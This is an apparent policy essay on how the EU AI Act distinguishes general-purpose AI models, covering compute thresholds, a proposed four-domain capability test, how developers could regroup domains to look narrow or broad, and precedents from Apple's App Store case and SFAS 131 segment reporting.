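Compute avoids the worst problem with a task count, because merging chess with video games doesn't change the number of operations in a training run. Two officials with the same records should reach nearly the same figure, and they can do so before anyone has tested the model. The Commission also likes that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable option at present.

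Using compute, however, is in some tension with the EU AI Act itself, because Recital 97 asks for a definition based on a model's "key functional characteristics", and compute measures what went into a model rather than what it can do.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that regulators who target general-purpose models end up relying on technical properties such as compute because the models' uses have little else in common. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use brings different risks. Rules for the whole model therefore tend to be broad but shallow. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications and their consequences.

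They also expect technical thresholds to miss some harmful systems and catch some harmless ones. A compute threshold, for example, can miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute and catch a climate model. It also goes out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, and it encourages them to design systems that stay just under it.

Their example of designing around a rule comes from European law on genetically modified crops, which targets recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which gave them crops with commercially useful traits. The risks may be as great as those of recombinant DNA technology, or greater.

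The Commission's criterion avoids some of these problems. A climate model that doesn't generate language, images or video from text falls outside it, however much compute was used in training. A small misinformation bot could also fall outside it, unless it was versatile enough to qualify under the exception in paragraph 20. The exceptions also weaken the incentive to keep training compute just below 10²³ FLOP, but only by bringing back the uncertainty that the threshold was supposed to remove.

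Wang and colleagues would accept technical proxies as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The 10²³ threshold, which triggers duties about documentation and copyright, does not easily meet the condition about risk. The Act's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP fits it better, because above that level the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce serious dangers. Still, a rough proxy is easier to defend at the lower threshold, because including a few narrow models by mistake does less harm when the duties are fairly light.

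None of this supports going back to task lists, because Wang and colleagues object to using generality as a legal category at all, whether a regulator measures it in operations or in tasks. The technical proxies they distrust include scores on capability benchmarks, and a count of tasks passed would be another such score.

### The position in 2026

The threshold was still 10²³ FLOP at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Mayer Brown dates the Commission's guidelines to 2026, but its description matches those the Commission published on its guidelines page on 18 July 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. None of the amendments Mayer Brown describes changes the definition of a general-purpose model.

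Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, evaluate them, require developers to withdraw them from the market and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so judges could end up deciding what makes two tasks distinct in a dispute over an expensive specialised model.

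The Commission has said it will keep looking for other ways to assess generality and may take benchmarks into account. Researchers have already written a four-domain test for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

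## The four-domain test written for the European Commission's research centre

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's mental abilities to decide whether it is general-purpose. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the study in October 2025 with five others by outside experts. The centre expects the findings to inform work under the AI Act, but the studies don't represent the Commission's position (*New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025).

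Burden and colleagues wanted a test that would fit the Act's definition, be easy to apply, be hard to get around and stay relevant for about two years. To measure breadth, they provide a list of domains, a way to test each one and several ways to combine the scores, but they leave the final pass mark and breadth threshold to the authorities.

### From 14 abilities to four, or six

The list of domains comes from psychology. Burden and colleagues take CHC theory as an inspiration and adopt a list of 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues used in 2021 to study how AI might affect jobs. The 14 include memory, vision, hearing, planning, navigation, communication and self-control. Burden and colleagues keep four:

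- **Attention and search**: focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet certain criteria
- **Comprehension and expression**: understanding language and expressing ideas
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction**: generalising from examples and learning from instructions
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning**: working with numbers and drawing conclusions

Burden and colleagues cut the list from 14 domains to four, partly to spare developers the work of testing them all. They also don't think a general-purpose model needs every ability. A robot has to coordinate its senses and movements, for example, but a model can do many demanding mental tasks without a body. They consider the four a minimum set and accept that a different selection may be defensible. They don't explain why attention is more necessary than planning or social understanding.

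Some evidence supports a different selection. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed the scoring method that the study uses. They rated test questions on 19 measures and checked which best predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Only two of the six best predictors, conceptualisation and logical reasoning, are on Burden and colleagues' list. Another two are forms of metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), which the list omits. This shows that someone could reasonably have chosen differently, but not that the four are wrong, because an ability can help predict test results without being essential to generality.

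Two of the four domains have subdomains. The comprehension and expression domain divides into verbal comprehension and verbal expression, and the reasoning domain divides into logical and quantitative reasoning. Counting the subdomains separately gives six domains. Zhou and colleagues made these splits after several rounds of discussion. They separated comprehension from expression because some tasks clearly require only comprehension.

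Attention and conceptualisation were not split. But conceptualisation covers forming new concepts, reasoning by analogy and generalising from examples, which another team might have listed separately. Another team might also have merged it with logical reasoning, because questions that require a lot of one tend to require a lot of the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper that many other taxonomies exist and that culture shapes all of them.

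Burden and colleagues give different numbers of domains for their test. In their summary and conclusions, they give four. In describing their experiment with pass counts, they write "at least N out of 5 domains", with N running from 1 to 6, and their chart of the results also goes up to six. The five is probably a slip, since N goes above it. The choice between four and six matters more, because it can change which models qualify.

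### How a domain gets its score

Burden and colleagues don't want to use a model's average accuracy on existing benchmarks, because some benchmarks are harder than others and some are easier to guess. They recommend the method of Zhou and colleagues, called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which scores a model by how difficult a question can get before the model fails half the time. It has four steps:

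1. A language model rates every question from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of each ability. A puzzle about overlapping categories might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for social understanding.
2. For each ability and level, the examiner keeps only the questions that are at that level and make no higher demand on anything else.
3. The examiner calculates how often the tested model succeeds at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve, *P*(*l*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*l* − *a*))), where *l* is the level and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls.
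4. The model's score is *a*, the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, which cover mental abilities, knowledge and task length. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

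This score, unlike an ordinary average, doesn't depend on how many questions of each difficulty the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if an examiner repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its score would still be 4.3.

The scores still depend on the list of domains because of step 2. A question counts towards logical reasoning only if it doesn't demand more of another listed ability than of logical reasoning, so adding or splitting an ability can remove questions from the calculation. The examples later in this section leave out this effect, and in them a merged domain's score is the mean of its parts' scores.

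Step 2 can also attribute a failure to the wrong domain when a model's abilities are uneven. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab describes this problem in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*. Suppose a model scores 6 for mathematics and other formal sciences but only 1 for natural sciences, and a question requires level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second. The model will probably fail because it is too weak in natural sciences, but the method records a failure in formal sciences. Specialised models tend to have uneven abilities, and their legal status is the most likely to be in doubt.

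Burden and colleagues would like to tie each level to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Testing the hardest questions directly would require about 100,000 people, so they suggest testing easier questions and extrapolating.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) have since tried this in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using school tests and other human data. They asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do, and fitted a separate scale to each ability. If each level is ten times rarer than the last, level 4 means one person in 10,000, but if it is only five times rarer, level 4 means one in 625. A pass mark of 4.0 in every domain may therefore be much stricter in some domains than in others. The Policy Lab considers the extrapolation to the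 world's population too fragile to use for now.

### Three settings tested on 15 models

Burden and colleagues tested how much the classification of 15 language models depends on the type of mean, the pass mark and the number of domains a model has to pass. The arithmetic mean lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. The geometric mean allows less of this, and the harmonic mean allows the least. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

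| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

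All three types of mean give the same classification for all 15 models at every breadth threshold from 1.00 to 5.00, in steps of 0.25. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest using the simplest, the arithmetic mean.

The level of the threshold matters much more. Eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, o1, at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 comes closest to what experts and users would intuitively call general-purpose, and they cite GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at that level. But GPT-4o's arithmetic mean in their table is 3.90, so it would not qualify.

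Burden and colleagues' other approach is to count the domains a model passes. If a model has to pass every domain, few qualify, and the number falls quickly as the pass mark rises. Requiring one domain fewer can change the status of several models, because many have similar scores. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring passes in three domains out of four "or a similar proportion", so that one weak area doesn't disqualify an otherwise capable model. With six domains, the same proportion would be four and a half, so an official would have to round up or down.

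They didn't test which models would change status if the list had six domains instead of four, or included planning instead of attention. They plot the domain scores but don't give the numbers, so a reader can't easily check this for the 15 models.

For averages, the effect of moving from six domains to four is easy to calculate. The average changes by

(*U* − *D*) ÷ 6,

where *U* is the model's mean score on the two undivided domains (attention and conceptualisation) and *D* is its mean score on the two divided ones (language and reasoning). The change is usually small. If the table shows averages over six domains, GPT-4o would reach 4.0 on the list of four only if *U* were at least 0.6 higher than *D*. Counts of passes are more sensitive.

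### One verbal domain or two

As an illustration, Burden and colleagues suggest that passing two or more domains could be enough for a model to count as general-purpose. A model competent only in verbal comprehension and verbal expression would pass two domains under a six-domain scheme and qualify. Under a four-domain scheme, it would pass only one and not qualify, even though its answers and the rule are the same.

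A model like this might be good at rewriting and summarising text but unable to reason about it. A program that only translates might not be scored at all, because Burden and colleagues first exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. But a small chatbot that follows instructions would stay in the test, and its status could depend on the number of verbal domains.

It makes sense to separate the two verbal abilities because some tasks require only one of them, but it also makes sense to combine them if "a wide range of distinct tasks" is supposed to mean more than being good with words. Requiring two passes is much more demanding on the list of four, where it means passing half of the domains, than on the list of six, where it means passing a third.

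In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, says the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant" if researchers then build statistical models that predict performance and use them to check which abilities matter. This is a good argument about prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Zhou and colleagues' predictions scored 0.84 with all 19 measures and 0.81 with only the best six. When two measures overlap, a predictive model can give less weight to each, but a count of passes weights every domain on the list equally.

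### Whether a new threshold can undo the change

Burden and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in a footnote. They say that the choice of what counts as a task goes together with the meaning of "wide range", and that broad domains and specific types of problem can have the same effect if "wide range" is "suitably specified". On this view, someone who changes the list can compensate by changing the threshold.

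The verbal model already poses a problem for this claim. For it to qualify on the list of four, an official would have to lower the threshold from two passes to one. But then a model that passes only attention would also qualify, even though it has just one pass out of six and failed the original rule.

A more serious problem is that the two lists can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as they do for two invented systems. The pass mark is 4.0.

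| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Verbal expression | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| **Passes out of six** | **4** | **3** |
| **Passes out of four** | **2** | **3** |

On the six-domain list, A has more passes because it is good at both parts of the two divided domains. On the four-domain list, those four passes become two. B loses no passes in the merger, because its reasoning scores of 4.6 and 3.8 give a passing average of 4.2.

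Suppose the original rule requires at least four passes out of six, so that A qualifies and B doesn't. No threshold on the list of four gives the same result, because a threshold of one or two lets in both systems, three lets in only B, and four lets in neither. A rule that requires passes in more than half of the domains makes A general and B narrow on the list of six, but B general and A narrow on the list of four.

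A different way of scoring merged domains wouldn't help. If a system had to pass both parts of a domain, B would fail reasoning and have two passes, the same as A, so no threshold on the number of passes could separate them. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* merges scores with the harmonic mean, which would give B 4.16 for reasoning, still a pass. Changing the pass mark wouldn't help either. From highest to lowest, A's four scores are 4.2, 4.2, 3.5 and 3.5, while B's are 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and 3.5, so B has at least as many passes as A at any pass mark.

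Systems A and B don't have unusual profiles. The gap between a model's arithmetic and harmonic means roughly indicates how uneven its scores are. Across the six domains, the gap is 0.03 for A and 0.04 for B, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for o1 in the study's table. Merging two domains can change which of two models ranks higher, even when their scores are balanced enough that the type of mean doesn't matter.

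Reading the footnote's "wide range" more generously, for example as a list of acceptable combinations instead of a number of passes, isn't enough either. Suppose System C has the same scores as B except that it gets 4.2 in both kinds of reasoning. C passes four of the six domains and qualifies under the original rule, while B doesn't. After the merger, B and C have identical scores in all four domains, so any rule that uses only those scores must give them the same result.

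The generous reading works in the other direction, because anyone who has the six scores can calculate the four merged ones. A rule for four domains can therefore always be rewritten for six, for example as "passes in at least three of these four groups". But the rewritten rule still contains the list of four domains. The official has moved the choice of domains into the definition of "wide range" and still has to defend it.

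With simple pass counts, the footnote holds in a few situations:

- **Every domain splits into the same number of parts, and the parts always pass or fail together.** If all four domains had split in two, three passes out of four would be equivalent to six out of eight. Because only two of the four have subdomains, an official would also have to count those two double on the shorter list.
- **A system has to pass everything, and a merged domain passes only if all its parts do.** Passing all four domains is then the same as passing all six.
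- **The rule only has to sort a particular group of systems, and the new list keeps them apart.** A suitable threshold exists if every system that should qualify has more passes on the new list than every system that shouldn't.

The last condition is easy to meet when systems score as far apart as o1 and Babbage-002, but harder when many models score close to the pass mark, as several of the 15 did when it was set at 4.0.

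The strongest models have since scored well above that level. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and reports that at least one has exceeded level 5 on every ability, although scores that high are less reliable because the test has no questions above level 5. A model that passes every domain counts as general on either list, so with a pass mark of 4.0 the choice between four and six domains would mainly affect smaller and more specialised models. But Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the pass mark as models improve, and a higher one could make the choice affect the leading models again.

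## How a developer could choose domains to look narrow or broad

Unlike Burden and colleagues, a developer would have a stake in which models pass the test. A rule that asks developers to describe their own systems might also let them choose the domains. Suppose a regulator restricts any system that passes at least half of the domains on a list, and lets the developer write the list.

Uuk and colleagues warn that developers may misrepresent what their systems can do to avoid scrutiny. Under this rule, a developer wouldn't have to, because it could run every test honestly, report every score, and still change the outcome by regrouping the domains.

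### Four ways to look narrower

With a pass mark of half the points, GPT-5 passes five of the ten broad abilities scored by Hendrycks and colleagues. The rule only just applies, so GPT-5's developer would need only a small change to the domains to alter the result.

The developer could make GPT-5 look narrower by merging two of its strong domains. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which could reasonably be combined as "school skills". It would then pass four domains out of nine instead of five out of ten.

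The developer could instead make the model look narrower by splitting a weak domain. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage, so splitting that domain turns one failure into three and lowers the share of passes from five out of 10 to five out of 12. Splitting some weak domains would have the opposite effect. GPT-5 fails visual processing as a whole but passes two of its four parts, so splitting that domain would raise the share to seven out of 13.

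A developer can also make a system look narrower by adding domains that it was never meant for. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure only mental abilities. A developer could add both and record two zeros, which again gives five passes out of 12. The developer can add as many of these domains as it likes. A system that passes *k* domains out of *n* drops below half once the developer has added 2*k* − *n* + 1 failures, so even a system that passes ten out of ten drops below half after 11 failures are added. Merging strong domains would not lower that system's score, because it would still pass every domain.

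Finally, the developer could merge a strong ability with a weak one so that the combined domain fails. GPT-5 earned six of the ten points for auditory processing and none for memory storage. Together they score six out of 20, which is a fail, and GPT-5 then passes four of nine domains. The developer could call the new domain "following a conversation over several days". Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that complex tasks rarely use only one ability. But the merger doesn't produce a fail if the stronger score is too high. Mathematics and memory storage together score ten out of 20, which is still a pass.

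| Change to the list of ten | Count | Share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50% | 57.0% |
| Merge reading and writing with mathematics | 4 | 44% | 52.2% |
| Split memory storage into three | 5 | 42% | 47.5% |
| Add motor skills and touch | 5 | 42% | 47.5% |
| Pair auditory processing with memory storage | 4 | 44% | 60.0% |

A developer could use any of the four moves to get around a rule based on the share, but only merging and pairing would get around a rule based on a count, because the other two only add failures, which don't change the count.

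When breadth is measured by an average, the first three moves work, but pairing hearing with memory storage raises GPT-5's average instead of lowering it. Their mean score is below GPT-5's overall average, and merging them gives them less weight.

A developer could also combine these moves by merging knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning into one domain, pairing auditory processing with speed, splitting memory storage into three, and adding motor skills and touch as two new domains. With working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing unchanged, there are still ten domains, and GPT-5 passes one. Its average is 25.5%, slightly below the 27% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4.

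A developer who wanted its AI to look broad would split the strong domains, merge the weak ones, and drop the irrelevant ones. It would also put each weak ability in the same domain as a strong one that can make up for it, as mathematics does for memory storage.

### How far GPT-5's results can move

A regulator could make this harder by requiring developers to use a published taxonomy. Suppose a developer has to keep the tree in *A Definition of AGI*, but can either leave each of the ten branches whole or split it into its narrow abilities. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different lists. One list keeps all ten branches whole, another splits them all to give 47 domains, and the rest mix the two levels. The table shows the extremes, with the pass mark still at half the points and every domain on a list weighted equally.

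| Result for GPT-5 | Branches split | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | Memory storage, auditory processing, speed | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Highest share | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, memory retrieval | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Lowest average | Memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, speed | 10.5 ÷ 29 (36%) |
| Highest average | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 16.3 ÷ 21 (78%) |

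The list starts with five passes in ten domains. A split lowers the share of passes if the domains it adds have a lower pass rate than the list so far. Splitting memory storage adds two domains and no passes, splitting auditory processing adds four domains and one pass, and splitting speed adds nine domains and three passes. These three splits bring the total to nine passes in 25 domains. Every other branch adds at least two passes for every three domains, so splitting any of them would raise the share.

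At the other extreme, splitting knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and memory retrieval adds 12 domains and 12 passes. Reasoning comes next, adding four domains and three passes. Because that is a 75% pass rate, splitting reasoning would slightly lower the overall rate of a list already at 77%.

A developer can raise or lower the average in the same way, using scores instead of passes. A single split can raise the share of domains passed while lowering the average, as with memory retrieval. As one domain, it fails with a score of 40%. Its two parts are fluency, which passes at 67%, and hallucinations, which scores 0%. Splitting it adds a pass but lowers that branch's average from 40% to 33%, so the split appears in both the list with the highest share and the list with the lowest average.

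On single-level lists, the average looked much steadier than the count, moving only between 54% and 61%. But when a developer can choose which branches to split, the average has a range of 41 percentage points, the same as the share, because the developer can then choose which abilities get the most weight. A regulator who switched from pass counts to averages to avoid this problem would not have gained much.

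GPT-5 passes fewer than half of the domains on only 115 of the 1,024 lists, about 11%, so an official who picked a list at random would usually restrict it. But the developer can choose the list, and splitting memory storage alone is enough to avoid the restriction.

If each developer chose its own list of domains, a less capable system could also look broader than a more capable one. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all 47 narrow abilities. Yet on the list most favorable to GPT-4, which splits knowledge, mathematics and memory retrieval, GPT-4 passes nine of 19 domains, or 47%. On the list least favorable to GPT-5, GPT-5 passes nine of 25, or 36%.

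Without the tree, almost any result is possible. To make GPT-5 look narrow, a developer could merge all 28 narrow abilities it passes into one domain and list the 19 failures separately, for one pass out of 20. The developer couldn't get the count to zero, because GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points, and its total would be below 50 if every domain scored below half. To make GPT-5 look broad, the developer could merge every failure with abilities that scored high enough for the combined domain to pass, and report 27 passes out of 27.

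| What the developer may do | Range of share | Range of average |
|---|---|---|
| Split all ten branches or none | 50–60% | 54–57% |
| Split any branches it likes | 36–77% | 36–78% |
| Ignore the tree | 5–100% | about 4–97% |

So an official tree does restrict the developer, but a good deal less than a rule that also fixes the level.

### Gato's 604 tasks

Developers don't usually want to look narrow. They have products to sell and papers to publish, and for most of the history of AI a long list of tasks has been worth advertising. A well-known example is DeepMind's Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described it as a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They trained it on what they counted as 604 distinct tasks.

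Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by later standards. Reed and colleagues chose that size so that it could control a robot in real time. The paper lists 596 control tasks, in which the system acts in a game, a simulation or the real world, and eight datasets of text and images. The table groups them by the environment they come from.

| Family | Tasks | Share of the 604 | Share of training batches |
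|---|---|---|---|
| DM Lab (finding the way in 3D worlds) | 254 | 42% | 9% |
| DM Control Suite (moving simulated bodies), four versions | 110 | 18% | 18% |
| Atari games, two sets | 79 | 13% | 20% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in grid worlds) | 46 | 8% | 9% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 7% | 9% |
| Modular RL (simulated bodies) | 38 | 6% | 8% |
| Five smaller control families | 24 | 4% | 12% |
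| Text and images | 8 | 1% | 15% |

Three families contain 443 of the tasks, or 73%, and six contain 95%. If each control family counted as one domain, and text and images together as one more, Gato would have at most 12 domains, about a fiftieth of the advertised number.

Even within a family, some entries are closely related. The DM Control Suite appears once with 30 tasks in which Gato receives the simulation state directly, and again with 28 tasks in which it works from pixels. Two randomised versions add 26 tasks each.

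By contrast, the language dataset MassiveText, a huge collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code, counts as one entry, the same as a single Atari game. The abilities that most resemble a modern chatbot's therefore make up about 1% of the count. Reed and colleagues clearly thought they were more important than that, since they gave text and images 15% of the training batches and DM Lab only 9%, although DM Lab has 42% of the tasks.

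Gato's headline result also depended on a pass mark of half the expert score, which it reached on more than 450 tasks. The expert was usually another AI system trained for that one task. The test covered only simulated control tasks, not the conversations or captions. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games.

DeepMind was not being evasive, since no rule depended on the number and Reed and colleagues published the breakdown that makes the regrouping possible. But it could have used the same paper to claim 604 domains under a law that rewarded breadth, for example with a subsidy, or 12 under a law that restricted it.

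### How developers choose which tests to report

Developers choose what to publish about their models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the most thorough study of these choices, covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, based on a 2025 mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in just under half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%.

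Developers also disagree about which domain a test belongs to. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". By relabelling a test, a developer can merge two domains without telling anyone. To compare the companies, Baack and colleagues had to write their own taxonomy, with eight broad categories and 22 finer ones.

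Some of the broadest labels cover fairly narrow tests. GPQA Diamond is one of the five most popular benchmarks in the category that Baack and colleagues call "general knowledge application", but its questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A developer using only this benchmark could report a pass in "general knowledge" without testing the model on history.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that benchmarks often differ between families of models, and sometimes between versions of one family. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) set out to compare models in eight domains, but had to substitute other benchmarks where developers hadn't published results for the ones it first identified. *Position* (2026) cites a finding by Roque and colleagues that the choice of datasets alone can make a large fraction of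 methods look "best in class".

Much of this has innocent explanations. Developers drop old tests when every good model gets nearly full marks, and a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code.

In a few cases, selection is harder to explain away. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

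*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Using different models for different domains would be a fifth move, and a powerful one, on a breadth measure. If one version passes coding and another passes conversation, the published results show two passes even though no single model passed both.

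None of the studies found a developer choosing domains to look narrow. The developers all wanted to look better, and since no rule has penalised breadth by counting domains, they had nothing to gain from looking narrow. The studies do show that developers are free to select and relabel, and that they do so. It is a fairly safe guess that they would also do this to look narrow if they had an incentive to.

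### What audits, reputation and regulators could catch

Different outside checks would help against different ways of manipulating the list of domains. A sceptic could argue that nobody would get away with the cruder tricks, because auditors would check the results, customers and journalists would laugh at an absurd list, and a regulator could refuse to accept it.

An auditor who reran the tests would catch false scores and results assembled from several models. The four regrouping moves are harder to catch, because every score behind them is correct. But an auditor who had the subscores could calculate the result on all 1,024 lists and point out that GPT-5 falls below half on only 115 of them. That wouldn't prove bad faith, but the regulator would know which lists to question. The auditor would also see that a failed domain such as "following a conversation over several days" contained a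 pass.

At present, outsiders would have to produce many of the results themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined almost 50,000 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98% had results reported by only one party. Nearly all the results also lacked some of the information needed to reproduce them.

An auditor could also ask a developer for its list of domains in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publicly pre-register the evidence that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Pre-registering domains would stop a developer from pairing abilities after seeing the scores. It would do less to prevent merging or splitting, because a developer doesn't need to run a test to know that its chatbot is good at reading and bad at remembering.

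Concern for reputation best deters companies from choices that look silly. A company would have to explain itself in public if it tested a chatbot on touch, scored hearing and long-term memory as one ability, or advertised a model as able to do almost anything and then told a regulator it was narrow. But splitting memory storage into three parts wouldn't embarrass a company, since the split comes from a paper by well-known researchers. Damage to reputation also depends on someone finding out. The public learned about the private versions of Llama 4 because researchers went looking for them.

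The regulator's own judgement is the strongest of the three checks, and European competition policy has already tested it. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on very large online services, including those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Apple argued that its App Store was five services, one each for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch, and that only the iPhone's exceeded the thresholds. It also claimed to have three web browsers, all called Safari, according to AppleInsider's *Apple told EU regulators it has three browsers, all called Safari*.

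The European Commission (2023) accepted that the five stores differed in their catalogues, screens and how often people used them. It still treated them as one service, because people use all five for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps. It also quoted Apple's own guidelines for developers, which describe a single App Store. In July 2026 the EU's General Court (2026) agreed with the Commission.

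The Act also forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around the thresholds, and lets the Commission demand information when it suspects them of doing so (Prighter, *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). A similar clause in an AI law could name all four moves, since developers could get around a breadth rule by merging domains as well as by splitting them.

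Such a clause would be easiest to enforce against padding and strange pairs, because the developer has no good reason for them. It would be much weaker against a developer that followed a published taxonomy. The Commission won the App Store case partly because the Digital Markets Act defines two services as distinct when people use them for different purposes. The AI Act has no similar test for whether two tasks are distinct.

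Even a written test can produce results that look inconsistent to outsiders. The European Commission treated the iPhone's and the iPad's operating systems as two services, so it had to investigate the iPad's separately, and brought it under the Act in April 2024. The court accepted the distinction because an operating system, unlike an app store, is tied to the hardware it controls.

The App Store dispute also took almost three years to get through the General Court, and Apple had to comply in the meantime. A developer in the same position would probably have replaced the model several times before the judgment.

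Dividing memory storage along lines that psychologists drew for their own reasons is therefore both the simplest split and the hardest to catch. A regulator could prevent it by requiring every branch to stop at the same level, but would then have to choose that level. Accountants have a longer record of what happens when nobody chooses the level, because companies once had wide freedom to define their own business segments.

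## What companies did when they could define their own business segments

IBM once reported its whole business to investors as a single segment. After American accounting rules changed in the late 1990s, it regrouped the same business into seven segments and restated its results.

A **reportable segment** is a part of a company whose results the company must publish separately, alongside company-wide totals. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) cites a survey of 140 leading stock analysts, most of whom considered segment results the most useful data they had.

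In 1976, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, issued SFAS 14, which required companies to report by "industry segment". The SEC's *Segment Reporting* quotes the definition, which covered any component that sold "a product or service or a group of related products and services", mainly to outside customers, for a profit. Companies had to report a segment separately if it made up at least 10% of revenue, operating profit or assets.

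SFAS 14 left companies to judge which products were "related". FASB later acknowledged that a diversified company could put all its operations into "a single, very broadly defined industry segment".

In 1997 FASB replaced the rule with SFAS 131, which ties segments to the way managers run the company. An "operating segment" is a part of the company that earns revenue and incurs expenses, has its own financial information, and has results that the "chief operating decision maker" regularly reviews when allocating resources. The decision maker can be a person or a group. General Motors named its president's council, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The new rule made it harder for a company that managed five businesses internally to tell investors it had only one. The 10% tests remained, though, and companies could still combine segments that were similar enough.

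### The same year under two rules

SFAS 131 required companies with several segments to restate at least two earlier years, so researchers could compare the same company's results for the same year under the old and new rules. Berger and Hann collected the restated figures by hand from annual reports.

Berger and Hann started with listed companies that had at least $20 million in sales. They dropped the 20% whose restated totals differed from the originals by more than 1%, to keep real changes such as acquisitions out of the comparison. This left 2,999 companies. They also merged segments that differed only in geography. PepsiCo, for example, had reported separate North American and international segments for both Frito-Lay and Pepsi-Cola, and they counted these as two segments instead of four.

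| Segments reported | Companies under SFAS 14 | Same companies under SFAS 131 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,335 (78%) | 1,792 (60%) |
| 2 | 334 (11%) | 524 (17%) |
| 3 | 193 (6%) | 376 (13%) |
| 4 or more | 137 (5%) | 307 (10%) |

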